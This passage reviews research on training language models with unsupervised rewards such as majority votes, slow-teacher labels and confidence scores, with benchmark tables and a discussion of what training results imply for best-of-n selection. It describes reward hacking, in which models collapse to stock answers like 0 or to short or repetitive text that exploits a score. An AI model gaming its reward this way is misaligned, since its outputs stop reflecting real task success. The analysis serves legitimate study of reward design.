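A model trained on majority-vote labels can become more accurate than the vote that supplied them. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without using the correct answers. Single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a vote over 1,024 answers from the original model. Random rewards can also raise Qwen models' benchmark scores, so part of this gain may not come from the votes.

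*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how the votes themselves could help. Each update combines the signals from many prompts, and at practical batch sizes a prompt's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless many other labels are wrong in a similar way.

Randomly reversing some of the labels can shrink the average training update without changing its direction. If a share ε of the rewards flips between 0 and 1, an answer with true reward r gets (1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) on average, which equals ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε and leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the labels reversed, the average update is therefore 40% of its correct size.

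Majority votes behaved much like this in their measurements. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. By a first-order estimate, the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those prompts. Reversing the same share of labels by a shared rule, which penalised the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, ruined the direction of the update.

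This is consistent with the collapses, because Wilson and colleagues measured how far the voting errors pointed the same way at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, long before the collapses on DAPO. A model that has begun to give one stock answer everywhere makes shared errors that do not cancel. Even in their experiment, the model trained on known answers ended with a more accurate majority vote on new problems.

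### Labels from a rephrased question or a slower model

Zhang and colleagues try to prevent collapse by taking the pseudo-label from a source other than the answers being rewarded. In their first version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every question, and the majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. The second version takes the majority answer from a "teacher", a slowly changing running average of the model's weights, so a sudden shift in the model hardly affects the labels. The third version does both.

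The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Training reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| Known answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 | 44.8 | 35.4 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
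| Both | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 |

On MATH500, training with the slow teacher produced over half the gain that training with known answers did, and on AMC it produced most of it. On GSM8K it did better than training with known answers, perhaps because those problems are easy enough for a model to learn from its own votes. The original model did far worse on GSM8K than on the harder MATH500, so much of the GSM8K gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

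Rephrasing alone did not prevent collapse on this training set, although it did on another. Training with the slow teacher stayed stable on both, but the training curves cover only about 300 steps, so it might still fail later. Neither change removes the flaw in the reward, because the model and its teacher still agree perfectly if they both answer 0 to everything or make the same mistake however a question is phrased.

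### Selecting and training with the same score

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, tested two confidence-based scores, first for selecting responses and then as additions to a training reward. One was self-certainty, computed from the 25 most likely tokens at each position. The other, UID-Conj, splits a response into 32 parts and measures the average entropy of each. It favours responses whose entropy varies widely overall but changes smoothly from one part to the next.

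They selected from pools of two, four and eight answers to mathematics questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three pool sizes.

| Selector | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| Highest self-certainty | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Highest UID-Conj | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Borda vote with self-certainty | 26.3 | 34.7 |
| Borda vote with UID-Conj | 27.0 | 34.2 |

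Even the largest gain over a majority vote is only about three questions out of 300. For the smaller model, Borda voting helped most clearly in small pools, where a majority vote is a weak baseline. In a pool of two, a majority vote is no better than a single sample, because the software keeps the first answer when the two disagree. A Borda vote returns the higher-scoring answer instead.

Gwak and Ritter trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 without using the correct answers. A sampled answer that disagreed with the majority got a reward of −1, and one that agreed got 1 plus or minus a bonus of at most 0.05, based on its score. The bonus can have a much larger effect than its size suggests, because the training method divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. When all eight answers in a group agree, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so it supplies the entire training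 signal.

Averaged over four benchmarks, the smaller model scored 25.9% before training and 25.5% after training on majority votes alone. It scored 27.5% when training added a self-certainty bonus and 27.6% when it added a UID-Conj bonus instead. On the three benchmarks not used in training, the model trained with UID-Conj scored 1.2 points higher than the one trained on votes alone (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.9). With the larger model, UID-Conj only matched majority votes alone, and self-certainty left the model slightly worse than before training.

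Shuffling the UID-Conj bonuses among the agreeing answers tests whether it matters which answer gets which bonus. The shuffled version did slightly worse on AIME and slightly better on two other benchmarks. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having any variation in reward.

The clearest gain came from fine-tuning on answers already known to be correct, with more weight on those that UID-Conj scored highly. This beat weighting the answers equally by 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.4. When Gwak and Ritter weighted the benchmarks by number of questions, the gain fell to 1.0 and its interval included zero.

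UID-Conj produced better models in fine-tuning than self-certainty did, but self-certainty was better at selecting good reasoning. Among correct answers, an AI judge preferred reasoning selected by self-certainty to a random choice more often than the reverse, by 12 to 13 percentage points. It preferred UID-Conj's selections less often than random ones, by 8 points for the smaller model and less than 1 point for the larger.

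### What training results imply for selection

If a model collapses when trained on a score, that is weak evidence that the score will select badly in best-of-n, because a fixed base model cannot learn to exploit the score. When the base model very rarely produces a particular meaningless text that scores highly, best-of-n can return that text at most n times as often as the base model does, which keeps it uncommon, whereas training can make it the model's usual output.

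Majority voting usually improves on a single sample when it only selects an answer, but training on the majority answers can make a model much worse. He and colleagues labelled each of 1,024 prompts with the majority answer from eight samples and kept those labels fixed through 1,024 training updates. Agreement with the labels reached 100%, but accuracy on three sets of new problems fell to zero. Much of the damage may have come from making so many updates on one batch of old answers, which could harm a model even with correct labels.

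Training results are a better guide to the direction of a score's bias in selection than to the size of the harm. Training on the product of token probabilities produced very short answers, and selecting by the equivalent sum of log-probabilities favoured short programs in the Codex experiment. Training on average log-probability produced repetition, as did selection with the same score in Kang and colleagues' work. A short training run can therefore show which features a score favours when it is optimised without constraint. A developer can then check whether ordinary candidates differ in those features. They often differ in length and repetition, but a base model seldom answers every question with 0.

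A score's success in training is not good evidence that it will select good answers either. Wrong labels on some prompts can cancel out across a training batch, but a user who asks one question gets the one answer selected for it, even if that answer is wrong.

How well selection is protected against over-optimisation also depends on how the base model was trained. If developers have already trained it on agreement, its samples nearly always agree, and a vote over 64 of them returns much the same answer as one sample would. Training on confidence can likewise make the model more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. If a developer later fine-tunes the model on the answers that best-of-n returned to users, each round of selection becomes a round of training, and n no longer limits how strongly the score is optimised.
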